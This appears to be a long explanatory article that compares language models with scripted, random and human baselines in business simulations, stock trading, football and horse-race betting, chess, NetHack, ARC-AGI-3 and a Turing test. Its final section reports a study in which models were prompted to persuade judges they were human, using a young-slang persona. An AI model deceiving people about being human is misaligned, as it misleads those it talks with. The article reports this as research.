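For seven of the eight models, this comparison agrees with the ranking. The exception is DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is $67,200 behind Rule on mean score but $13,620 ahead in the same seat.

The contradiction arises because the same-seat comparison uses only three of DeepSeek V4 Flash's 24 results, the ones from the markets with all eight models. Its average in each group of markets follows from the differences that Yan and colleagues publish:

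| Markets | DeepSeek V4 Flash's average score |
|---|---|
| All eight models (3 markets) | -$55,400 |
| Rule in GPT-6 Astra's seat (3) | -$275,000 |
| Rule in GPT-5.6 Sol's seat (3) | -$234,200 |
| Rule in another rival's seat (15) | -$70,300 |
| All 24 | -$114,500 |

The same-seat comparison leaves out the markets where DeepSeek V4 Flash did worst, which were those missing one of the two strongest models. Rule also happened to do worse than usual in this seat, averaging about -$69,000. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged -$55,400, which gives it a small lead of about $13,600.

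DeepSeek V4 Flash surprisingly did worse when Rule replaced GPT-6 Astra, a strong competitor. This may be partly because, according to the accounts, it spent between $150,000 and $320,000 more on innovation projects after the change. Yan and colleagues don't claim that Astra's absence caused the extra spending, because all the other companies were changing their behaviour too.

An owner choosing between DeepSeek V4 Flash and Rule to run one company against these seven rivals should look at the same-seat figure. The mean over many markets is more informative if the owner doesn't know who the rivals will be. But a lead of $13,620 is too small to settle the choice in either case.

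### How stable are the differences?

Yan and colleagues ran all the markets for one seed twice more. Averaging the three runs on that seed turns DeepSeek V4 Flash's lead of $13,620 into a deficit of $78,930. In the market with all eight models, it scored about -$71,000, -$128,000 and -$177,000 in successive runs. Because the seed was the same, this variation came from the models' decisions, and it was several times larger than the lead.

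The results at the top and bottom of the table are much more certain. GPT-6 Astra made a profit in all 24 of its markets and GPT-5.6 Sol in 23, and both beat Rule in the same seat on every seed. Rule finished ahead of the bottom five models in all three runs of the repeated seed. The result for Qwen 3.8 Max is less certain, because its average changed sign between those runs and it finished just behind Rule in one of them.

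The effects on rivals are even less stable. The other seven companies together ended $350,330 better off when GPT-6 Astra took a seat instead of Rule, but $221,220 worse off when GPT-5.6 Sol did. A model can therefore beat the script partly at its competitors' expense. The effect on rivals also depends on which script the model is compared with. On the repeated seed, Astra's rivals did better with Astra than with Rule, but worse with Astra than with No Action. Only four of the 56 effects of one model on another had an average larger than their standard deviation over five comparisons.

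### An online shop, with people for comparison

None of this shows how well a competent person would do. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) includes people as well as a fixed rule. The task is to run an online shop for 365 simulated days, choosing among 98,843 products whose details and sales histories come from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. The shop starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and it can list 50 products at a time. It holds no stock, so when a customer orders something, the shop buys it from the supplier at once and gets the customer's money days later, if the order goes well.

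Every day, the rule removes any product that hasn't sold for seven days, or whose supplier has changed the price, withdrawn the product or delayed shipping. It then fills the empty places with products that match keywords in the daily market report. The models can look up the same supplier problems and read the same report, so the rule has no information they lack.

Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses. ReAct gives a model little more than the shop's 26 tools, while Hermes adds features such as running code, planning and saving reusable instructions. The table shows the shop's average final net assets over three runs, in thousands of yuan. The rule averaged 24.5.

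| Model | ReAct | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 16.7 |

Ten of the 16 model-harness combinations finish above the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 beat it in both harnesses, DeepSeek-V4-Pro loses in both, and the other four models beat it in only one. Three of the averages (both of Kimi K2.6's, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's with Hermes) are within 600 yuan of the rule's, so a few more runs could easily reverse those results.

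Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes has the highest average, but its results are also inconsistent. Their standard deviation is 55% of their mean, compared with 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol with ReAct. An owner who could run the shop only once might reasonably prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three people with no e-commerce experience each ran the shop for the full simulated year and averaged 217,610 yuan. Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes made more than twice as much as the rule but only 27% of the human average. On a skill-score scale with the rule at 0 and the human average at 1, it scores 0.18.

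The people handled an average of 9,442 orders, compared with 3,398 for the busiest model set-up and 1,605 for the rule, although their profit margin of 35.3% was lower than in 14 of the 16 model set-ups. They also got better at following the seasons, while the rule's products stayed close to average demand for the catalogue all year. The rule keeps products in stock but doesn't choose them well. Three people is a small sample, and they used a dashboard instead of the models' tools, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap this large.

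### What a rule with inside information can prove

A third simulation, *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), compares models with a far stronger script. Each model runs a supermarket for 180 days, with 96 products and five suppliers for each. It starts with 30,000 and pays 600 a day in rent. The script, called the oracle policy, finishes with a net worth of 131,510. GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, finishes with 24,351, less than it started with.

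Unlike the models, the oracle can read a quality score for every supplier and the exact effect of each news event on demand and costs. A model has to detect poor suppliers, which cause returns and bad reviews, from return rates and customer ratings, and it gets only the text of the news. Zhang and colleagues also chose some of the oracle's settings by trying different values in the simulator, and they call the oracle a privileged reference rather than a competitor.

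The oracle's score shows that the supermarket can make a lot of money, so the models' losses don't come from an impossible task. The oracle follows a hand-written policy that nobody has shown to be the best, so its score isn't an upper limit. The score also doesn't show that a simple rule beats GPT-5.5 on equal terms. Testing that would require a version of the script that judges suppliers by their return rates and ratings and ignores the hidden effects of the news.

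Secret information probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the oracle and the models. The oracle adjusts prices or orders for 38 products a day, while the most active model does so for about eight. It also sets each price to the one that earned the most in past sales, using records the models can see too. An ordinary script could do both. But the secret quality scores also matter. Across all their runs, the models chose the best supplier for 21.5% of the products they ordered, hardly better than picking one of the five at random.

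A null agent, which buys and sells nothing, would also be useful as a low baseline. The opening budget covers 50 days of rent, and the oracle's code ends a run after ten days in a row with negative funds. If that limit applies to every run, a null agent would last about 60 days. In their best runs, Grok-4.3 lasted 58 days and GLM-5.1 lasted 60.

### A coffee roaster and a start-up

In *CoffeeBench*, Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) give their script only information that the models can also get. Six companies grow, roast and sell coffee for 90 simulated days. The model being tested runs one of the two roasters, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs each of the other five. The script, HeuristicRoaster, is more elaborate than Rule. It bases its prices on its costs and the market, sells off beans that are about to expire, and stocks up before a festival. A second script, PassiveRoaster, only waits.

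Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned an average of $15,925 as the tested roaster, and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro also finished above HeuristicRoaster's $3,163, while GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash finished below it. All eight beat PassiveRoaster, which lost $2,806 every time.

HeuristicRoaster's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of $3,475 over three runs. The script's rules are fixed, but it trades with five companies run by a language model, and their behavior changes from run to run. With so few runs, only Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are clearly ahead of the script, and no model is clearly behind it.

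*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a greedy script at running a start-up for a simulated year. The script always accepts the best-paid job on offer and assigns the whole staff to it. This is risky because about a third of the clients secretly increase the work after the company accepts, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. These clients pay well, so a rule based only on pay cannot avoid them. The paper charts the script's result next to the models', but its written analysis covers only the models.

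One of those models, Gemini 3 Flash, behaved much like a script. It repeated the same four commands every turn: accept a job, assign all eight employees, start work and move time forward. It accepted 12 jobs from the dishonest clients and failed every one, but still turned the opening $200,000 into an average of $394,000 and came fifth of twelve. Seven models finished with less than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6, which kept notes on which clients to avoid, averaged $1.27 million. These results date from April 2026, and newer models have since replaced most of the twelve.

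### Where the simulations agree

In all three simulations that publish scores for a fixed rule without inside information, the strongest models beat the rule by a wide margin. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in MerchantBench in July 2026 and in CEO Arena that September. GPT-6 Astra did so in CEO Arena and in CoffeeBench in late 2026, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 did slightly better.

Not every recent model beats a fixed rule. DeepSeek V4 Pro finished below the rule in CEO Arena and in both MerchantBench harnesses. Gemini 3.8 Flash finished below it in CEO Arena and CoffeeBench, although the CoffeeBench result is uncertain. An older version's results may also not predict a newer version's. Claude Sonnet 5 came second to last in CEO Arena, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first in CoffeeBench, though differences between the businesses and harnesses may explain some of the improvement.

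The rules themselves performed poorly. Rule lost money in CEO Arena, and the shop rule in MerchantBench made about a ninth of what three beginners did. A model can therefore beat one of these rules and still be far from running the business well, though losing to one indicates a serious problem, at least if the gap holds up over repeated runs.

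## Do language models beat simple strategies in trading and betting?

An investor can make money just by owning shares while prices rise, whereas the simulated companies in the last section had to sell something. If the market rises 12%, a model that makes 8% by picking stocks has done worse than someone who bought and held an index fund. Language models often make money in trading tests, and some beat simple strategies for a few months, but there is little evidence that they choose stocks well. In the football and horse-racing tests below, every model loses money on average.

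### What a simple investor would have earned

The usual baseline is buy-and-hold, which buys on the first day and sells on the last. It can hold an index fund or, in the equal-weight version, split the money equally among all the stocks the agent can buy. Trend-following rules trade more often. A common one buys a stock when its average price over recent days rises above its average over a longer period, and sells when the recent average falls back below the longer one.

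An agent can beat these rules without any skill. Suppose it keeps half its money in an index fund and half in cash. If the market falls 10%, the agent loses only 5% and beats buy-and-hold by five points, although it knows nothing about any company. Analysts remove this effect by fitting an equation to the portfolio's daily returns:

```
portfolio return - cash return
    = alpha
    + beta * (market return - cash return)
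    + style exposures * style returns
    + random error
```

Beta measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, and is 0.5 for the half-invested agent. The styles are groups of stocks that tend to move together, such as fast-growing companies or recent winners. Alpha is the return that market and style exposure don't explain. If the half-invested agent gained 7% in a year when the market gained 10%, market exposure would explain about 5% and, if its styles explained none of the rest, its alpha would be about 2%.

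### Six models in three markets

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models this way on rta-bench-1, a benchmark that replays three periods of the US stock market: a rally from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, the model receives prices, recent headlines and its own portfolio, and chooses among 56 large companies. Its orders go through at the next morning's opening price, with trading costs. It can hold up to ten stocks and keep the rest of its money in cash.

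The table shows average returns, in percent, from runs that hid the companies' names and the dates to make it harder for a model to remember what happened next.

| | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8 | -3.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | -5.3 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3 | -8.4 | 13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 7.4 |
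| Llama 3.2 3B | -0.6 | -1.6 | 10.6 |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0 | -5.9 | 67.4 |
| Equal-weight buy-and-hold | 11.4 | -12.4 | 40.1 |
| S&P 500 index fund | 12.1 | -18.6 | 17.2 |

The trend rule made more than every agent in 2026 and 2020. In 2022 it lost 5.9%, and five of the six models did better. The trend rule was the most successful of the five textbook rules tested. The other four returned between -6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, and four of the models beat all of them, so the results don't show that simple rules in general beat language models.

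The 2020 returns are inflated because Wang chose companies that are large today, and companies usually become large by doing well. This is why the equal-weight portfolio returned 40.1% while the index fund returned 17.2%. The models and the trend rule chose from the same favourable list.

The models lost less than the index fund in 2022 mainly because they held a lot of cash. They had an average of 44% of their money in stocks that year, compared with 57% in 2026. They timed the market poorly in 2020, with 69% in stocks at its peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, when most of the rebound was over.

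Wang ran the models 91 times, with and without real names, and no run had a statistically significant alpha. However, a single run can reliably detect only a large alpha, because an estimate from about a year of daily returns has a standard error of roughly 7.2 percentage points. The estimated alpha has to be around 14% a year to be significant, so a model that really added 5% a year would usually go undetected. The average over all the runs is more precise, at -2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from -4.7% to 0.1%. The models' stock picking therefore probably added nothing and may have reduced returns.

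These are small and mid-size models. The strongest models of late 2026 weren't in the test and could do better.

### A random stock on the same day

Each run produces only one final return but contains many decisions, so Wang also compared those decisions with chance. For every purchase or sale, a program replaces the model's stock with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and direction the same. If the model bought a bank stock on Monday, the program buys a random bank stock on Monday. The program repeats this for the whole run 1,000 times, then ranks the model's average result among the random ones. If the model had no skill at choosing stocks, its runs would have an average percentile rank of 50.

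Their actual average was 54. If all 91 runs were independent, chance would typically move the average by about three points, so 54 isn't convincing evidence of skill. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected at each end by chance. The models also tended to sell too early. Over the next five days, the stocks they sold beat the index fund by an average of 0.32 percentage points.

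Keeping the day and sector fixed cancels out most of the effect of a rising market, but it also gives a model no credit for picking the right sector or buying at the right time. To test the choice of sector, Wang replaced every holding in each portfolio with a random stock and kept the amounts the same. The models' returns had an average rank of 48 against stocks from the same sectors and 55 against stocks from any sector, so their choice of sectors may have helped a little.

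All five models that traded regularly tended to choose stocks of companies with good news. But when Wang hid the headlines from two of them, their returns changed by only -0.3 points on average, with an interval from -3.4 to 2.7.

Mistimed news can also make a scripted rule look much better than it is, which makes it an unfair baseline for a model. One rule in the study buys a stock for a day after good company news and bets against it after bad news. It earned 0.32% per trade when the program matched headlines to prices by date. But many of those headlines appeared in the evening, so the rule was trading at that afternoon's closing price on news that had not yet been published. When the program withheld each headline until its publication and traded at the next opening, the same rule lost 0.067% per trade.

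### Why the 2025 benchmarks look more favourable

Language models look better in two benchmarks from 2025. In *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), 13 models traded 20 stocks from the Dow Jones index over 82 trading days, from March to June 2025. An equal-weight buy-and-hold strategy returned 0.4%.

According to the abstract of the second version of their paper, most models "struggle to outperform" buy-and-hold, but according to the results section, most of them outperform it. The results table supports the second statement. Eight of the 13 models earned more than buy-and-hold, with returns from 1.1% to 2.5%. GPT-5 returned 0.3%, slightly less than buy-and-hold.

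*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) ran 21 models on live prices for 50 trading days from August to October 2025. Every model returned between 1.78% and 6.25% on stocks. The models were prompted to try to beat a reasonable baseline, such as an equal-weight portfolio, but neither the text nor the tables give that portfolio's return. The results therefore aren't evidence that any model beat buy-and-hold.

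Yu and colleagues checked whether the models were guessing. They recalculated the returns with every decision delayed by a few days, which should make no difference if the decisions are random. On stocks, a two-day delay raised the average return by only 0.03 points. On the prediction market Polymarket, delays lowered returns by about two points. But 17 of the 21 models lost money there, so a null agent that held only cash would have come fifth. The same agent would have come last on stocks.

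Much of the apparent disagreement with rta-bench-1 comes from the choice of reference. The six models in Wang's table have 18 average returns, one for each model in each period. The number that look successful depends on the test:

| Test | Averages that pass, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Made a profit | 13 |
| Beat the index fund | 7 |
| Beat equal weight | 6 |
| Beat the trend-following rule | 5 |

A study of 2022 alone would have shown all six models beating both forms of buy-and-hold. StockBench doesn't report alpha, so market or style exposure could likewise explain why some of its models beat buy-and-hold.

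Holding cash doesn't explain every result, though. When Chen and colleagues tested two other periods, every model did worse than buy-and-hold as the market fell and better as it rose. A cautious investor would do the opposite, as the models in rta-bench-1 did. The models Chen and colleagues tested may have preferred stocks that swing more than average, which would explain their results, but without exposure figures that is only a guess.

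The models' returns also seem to depend largely on which stocks they are given to trade. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% with a list of five stocks, made 3.2% with ten and 1.9% with twenty, and lost 0.5% with thirty. GPT-OSS-120B, a much weaker trader in the main test, lost 5.7% with the same five stocks and made 2.5% with the same ten.

Luck can strongly affect the results of short tests. If returns in StockBench were as noisy as those in rta-bench-1, an alpha measured over 82 days would have a standard error of about four percentage points, roughly twice the best model's lead over buy-and-hold. The actual standard error may be smaller, because a portfolio drawn from 20 stocks can stay close to an equal-weight portfolio of the same 20. Still, one four-month period isn't enough to tell whether a two-point lead would last.

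The number of runs explains less. In rta-bench-1, two runs of the same model with different seeds ended 5.2 points apart on average, although the seed only changed the codes that hid the companies' names. The best and worst models in 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a single run can't rank most of them. But Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, and some were fairly consistent. Qwen3-235B-Think beat buy-and-hold by 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 across runs. Kimi-K2, which ranks first on their combined measure of return and risk, beat it by 1.5 points with a standard deviation of 1.7, so its lead is much less certain. LiveTradeBench reports one result per model, and nobody can repeat its 50-day trading period.

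Both 2025 benchmarks also leave out trading costs. Buy-and-hold incurs them once, while an agent that adjusts its portfolio every day incurs them repeatedly, so including them would probably shrink the models' leads.

Agents in a live market can also be compared with the people trading there. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) compared the trading agents on their own platform with ordinary cryptocurrency traders over the same four days in August 2026. The agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, and the people on 50%. Nearly all the agents used the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, and followed instructions from the platform's users, so the gap doesn't establish that language models in general trade worse than people.

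### Betting on a football season

Holding stocks makes money on average in a rising market, but betting at random loses money because bookmakers set odds so that they pay out less than they take in. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model received past results, player statistics and real bookmakers' odds, with new results after every matchday, and wrote its own prediction programs. It had to place at least one bet per matchday, but the bet could be as small as a penny.

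One of the baselines is Dixon-Coles, a statistical model from 1997. It estimates each team's strength in attack and defence from past scores, giving recent matches more weight, and uses these estimates to calculate probabilities for the next match. A bettor can then look for odds that seem too generous. The table shows how much each bettor gained or lost, with the language models' results averaged over five runs.

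| Bettor | Return |
|---|---|
| Person with experience of football models | +5.1% |
| AI researcher new to betting | -4.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | -7.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | -11.2% |
| Dixon-Coles | -15.4% |
| GLM-5 | -51.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | -66.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | -89.6% |

Dixon-Coles beat three of the five models, finishing behind GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, while the two human baselines finished ahead of every model's average. Grady and colleagues give this count for Dixon-Coles in one place, but in another they incorrectly write that both it and the human baselines outperformed all five models.

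The order near the middle of the table is uncertain. GPT-5.4's five runs ranged from a loss of 32.9% to a gain of 34.1%, so the four-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Dixon-Coles is weak evidence that either is better. GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each beat Dixon-Coles in at least one run, while Kimi K2.5 lost to it in every run. All the results also come from a single season.

The season ended before the models' training data did, so that data may have included some of the results. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of the opening match in its reasoning but decided to use its prediction program, as instructed. Knowing results could only have helped the models against Dixon-Coles, which uses only the data it is given.

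Dixon-Coles isn't a hard baseline to beat, either. The real starting bankroll was £220, and the season had 120 matchdays. A script that bet one penny on each matchday could lose at most £1.20, or about 0.5% of its bankroll. It would have finished ahead of Dixon-Coles, all five models' averages and the AI researcher. One run of GPT-5.4 came close to this strategy, switching to penny bets for 60% of the matchdays after deciding that it couldn't predict results better than the bookmakers.

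### Backing the favourite

*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models, including much newer ones, on 324 Japanese horse races from early 2024. Before each race, the models' prediction programs estimated every horse's chance of winning. The benchmark then bet 100 yen on the horse each program ranked first.

The simple strategy of backing the favourite, the horse with the lowest odds, lost 19.4% of the money staked in these races. Eighteen of the 29 models lost less, led by MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 6.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 7.8%. None made a profit, partly because the racing authority keeps about 20% of all money bet.

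The favourite still won 34.0% of the races, more than any model's top picks. GPT-6 Astra had the best rate among the models, at 30.0%. Favourites pay less when they win, so a bettor who picks fewer winners can still lose less money than one who always backs the favourite. The betting public also predicted the races better than every model on a score that uses the full set of probabilities. Whether the favourite is a strong or a weak baseline therefore depends on the measure.

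The favourite rule also uses the odds, which the models can't see. Xie and colleagues hide them because every model they tried copied the market's forecast when it could see the odds. Hiding the odds makes it more impressive that 18 models lost less than the rule, and less surprising that none forecast the races as well as the public.

The differences in returns are also uncertain. GPT-6 Astra returned 92.2 yen for every 100 staked and won 30% of its bets, so a winning ticket paid about 307 yen on average. Even if every winning ticket had paid exactly that, the return over 324 races would have a standard error of about eight percentage points, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over the favourite is less than twelve points.

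The benchmark also included a staking rule that bets on a race only when the forecast suggests that the odds are generous, and never risks more than 1% of the remaining money. A model that recognised its forecasts were no better than the market's would rarely bet and would keep most of its money. All 29 models still lost money on average, from 3.2% for GPT-6 Astra to 67.5% for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model. Xie and colleagues examined nine of the models more closely and found that all nine overestimated how often the horses they bet on would win.

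## Do language models beat random and scripted players in games and conversation?

In a 2025 test, most language models lost more chess games than they won against a player that picked moves at random. Chess depends much less on luck than a season of betting does, and a random player constantly gives away pieces, so anyone who knows how to deliver checkmate should win nearly every game.

### Chess against a player that moves at random

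In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had each model play at least 30 games as Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. On its turn, the model can get the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It loses if it gives three invalid replies to the same request or goes ten rounds of conversation without moving. A game that reaches 100 moves by each side is a draw.

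The score counts a win as one and a draw as a half. A second random player in the model's place would score about 50%, or slightly less because White moves first. Of the 79 model configurations (some are the same model at different reasoning settings), only 13 scored above 50%, and all 13 were reasoning models. Another 35 lost every game.

However, the random player rarely won through its chess moves. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in each way for the 44 configurations that scored above zero.

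| How the game ended | 15 reasoning configurations | 29 others |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave checkmate | 45.4 | 0.7 |
| Draw | 30.2 | 24.6 |
| Random player gave checkmate | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Model broke the format or the rules | 24.4 | 71.9 |

The reasoning models never lost by checkmate, and about 96% of the other models' losses came from invalid replies or running out of rounds. These two causes accounted for every loss by the 35 lowest-ranked configurations. Counted per move, 62% of the models' errors were replies that the harness couldn't interpret, and 38% were illegal moves. Some models chose an illegal move just after receiving the list of legal ones.

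Disappointing scores can therefore have very different causes. GPT-4 32K followed the format perfectly but drew 97% of its games and scored 48.5%, about what a random player would get. DeepSeek-R1 won 23% of its games and lost none by checkmate, but it lost 60% through invalid replies. When Kolasani and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1's suggestions with those of a weaker player, GPT-4.1 mini, and had GPT-4.1 write the final reply, the score rose from 32% to 63%.

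The harness also affected the scores of models that could already play. The reasoning model o4-mini, at its low setting, scored 73.3% in the standard set-up and 96.7% when the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves, so that the model only had to name its move.

A harness could prevent many losses by making a random legal move whenever it can't read the model's reply. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of puzzle games, suggests this as one option for people who build agents for its games. But if a model often needed these random moves, its score would partly reflect random play.

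### Where chess stands now

Beating a random player is weak evidence of chess skill. At its low setting, o3 scored 96.3% against a random player but 3.0% against a chess engine set to about the level of a decent club player. According to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, its maintainers began by testing models against the random player in 2024, when most could barely compete, and added the engine in 2025 after reasoning models had mastered the easier opponent.

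The strongest models now play chess far better than a random player. In November 2026, the online ranking *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* put Gemini 4 Carbon at 2,243, GPT-6 Astra at 1,996 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1,867, each at its best setting. The site fixes its random player's rating at 400. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 1,600 points over the random player corresponds to an expected score of 99.99%.

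Even so, 70 of the 136 model configurations rank below the random player, which has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games. Most of the 70 are older models or have reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 4.5 has a rating of 1,010 with high reasoning and 175 without it. Illegal moves are again a large part of the reason, because a second one forfeits the game. The ten highest-rated configurations each made a legal move on the first attempt at least 98% of the time, and none of the 70 reached that rate.

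Many of these ratings are preliminary. Gemini 4 Carbon's is based on 13 games, and some models have played only one. GPT-5.5 at its high setting, from April 2026, is rated 378, just below the random player, but its interval runs from 258 to 498, so it could easily be the better player.

### Hand-written bots in NetHack

A random player picks legal moves by chance, so playing against it tests whether a model has any competence at all. A bot written by experts is a much harder test because it uses what people have learned about the game.

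NetHack is a text-based adventure game in which the player descends through about 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieves an amulet and escapes. The levels differ in every game, and death is permanent. In a 2021 NetHack competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, entrants could write a bot by hand or train a neural network.

Hand-written bots took the top three places in the 2021 NetHack Challenge. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) report in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that the best bot's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry, and its best single game scored about five times as high as the neural entry's best. That neural entry was itself a hybrid, with a network trained to fight monsters and hand-written rules for most of the rest, including when to fight. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, put the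 bots' median score at over four times that of the neural agents, perhaps because they were counting only purely neural ones.

The winning bot, AutoAscend, chooses among strategies according to the state of the game. It explores until it notices a monster, switches to combat, and breaks off to heal if its health gets too low. In combat, it gives each of 34 possible actions a score and takes the highest. Its rules for food are simpler:

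1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none, eat stored rations when hungry.
3. If fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

This expert knowledge is hard for a network to discover by trial and error, because the effect of a meal may appear hundreds of turns later. Entrants also wrote long-term plans into their bots, such as finding a particular town. They often wrote many thousands of lines of code, so calling AutoAscend a trivial baseline would be misleading.

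It still played poorly by human standards. Its median score of 5,300 is just above beginner level, and no entry came close to finishing the game.

The leading learned agents were networks trained on the game, not language models, so the bots' 2021 margin can't be applied to today's language models. A language model's training data probably includes NetHack guides, which would remove part of the bots' advantage, but the model would still have to apply that knowledge over tens of thousands of moves. A fair comparison would give AutoAscend and a current model the same starting characters, because scores depend heavily on the character's role, such as Valkyrie or tourist.

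### Simple exploration in ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark of games that players haven't seen before, so nobody can write expert rules for them in advance. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

The obvious script for such a game tries actions systematically. Scripts and small trained networks that did this scored well ahead of language models in a preview competition in the summer of 2025. The winner, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a network that learned which actions would change the picture. The second-place program, which built a map of the game's states, scored 6.71%.

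A third explorer, the program in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), needed no training. It divides the picture into objects, tries the most noticeable ones first and records where each action leads so it can return to untested actions. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six preview games, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time. Like the script that completed the household chores in ALFWorld, it did well by searching in an orderly way.

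ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were "too friendly to random search". For the full benchmark, its developers screened the games with random play. A random player should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they allowed some leeway for the easy opening levels. In one public game, for example, a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the first level.

The scoring also penalises search. For each completed level, the benchmark divides a good human player's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result. An agent that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% for that level. On the official leaderboard, a run also stops at five times the typical human number of actions, where finishing the level would earn about 4%. An agent that searches at length could therefore complete many levels and still score close to zero, so tests of such agents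 should report levels completed as well as the score.

Language models started out near zero too, then improved abruptly.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The March figure is the best score among the four models in *ARC-AGI-3*, and the May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. These scores aren't directly comparable with StochasticGoose's 12.58% on the preview, which used different games.

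The September results are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns, which accounts for the large difference between the two scores. With the Provider Adapter and the maximum reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels. Trying everything in turn can't produce that result, so the model must be figuring out how the games work.

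Scripts are still relevant to these games despite its success. In another harness that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own search programs, including a maze solver that it extended with rules for combat and moving guards. The successor to StochasticGoose, which won a prize in the 2026 competition, uses a small language model that writes code.

### ELIZA in the Turing test

Human judges score Turing tests, and they may be careless. Researchers can use a scripted chatbot to check whether the judges are paying attention.

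Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each round, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the person. The study tested GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 405B with two prompts each. The short prompt contained instructions to convince the judge that the model was human, and the longer one added instructions to act like a shy young person who uses internet slang. GPT-4o had only the short prompt.

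The fourth system was ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that replies by applying fixed rules to what the user types. The table shows the percentage of the time that judges chose each system over the real person.

| System | Undergraduates | Online workers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69.2 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45.4 | 64.7 | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.1, short prompt | 26.4 | 47.1 | 38.2 |
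| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 27.7 | 42.1 | 35.5 |
| ELIZA | 18.3 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 16.7 | 25.4 | 21.6 |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if judges can't reliably pick out the real person, meaning that they choose the system as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%. Judges who guessed at random would also choose each system about 50% of the time, so every system would pass. But the actual judges chose ELIZA only 23.3% of the time, which shows that they could often tell a machine from a person.

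The check matters most for Llama's 45.4% among undergraduates, which careless judging could have produced. It matters less for GPT-4.5's 73% with the persona, because random guessing pulls a rate towards 50%.

ELIZA's score doesn't prove that every judge was attentive. If all the mistakes about ELIZA came from blind guessing, nearly half of the verdicts must have been guesses, since a guess is right half the time. But the judges' explanations suggest that many of the mistakes had another cause. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect from an AI.

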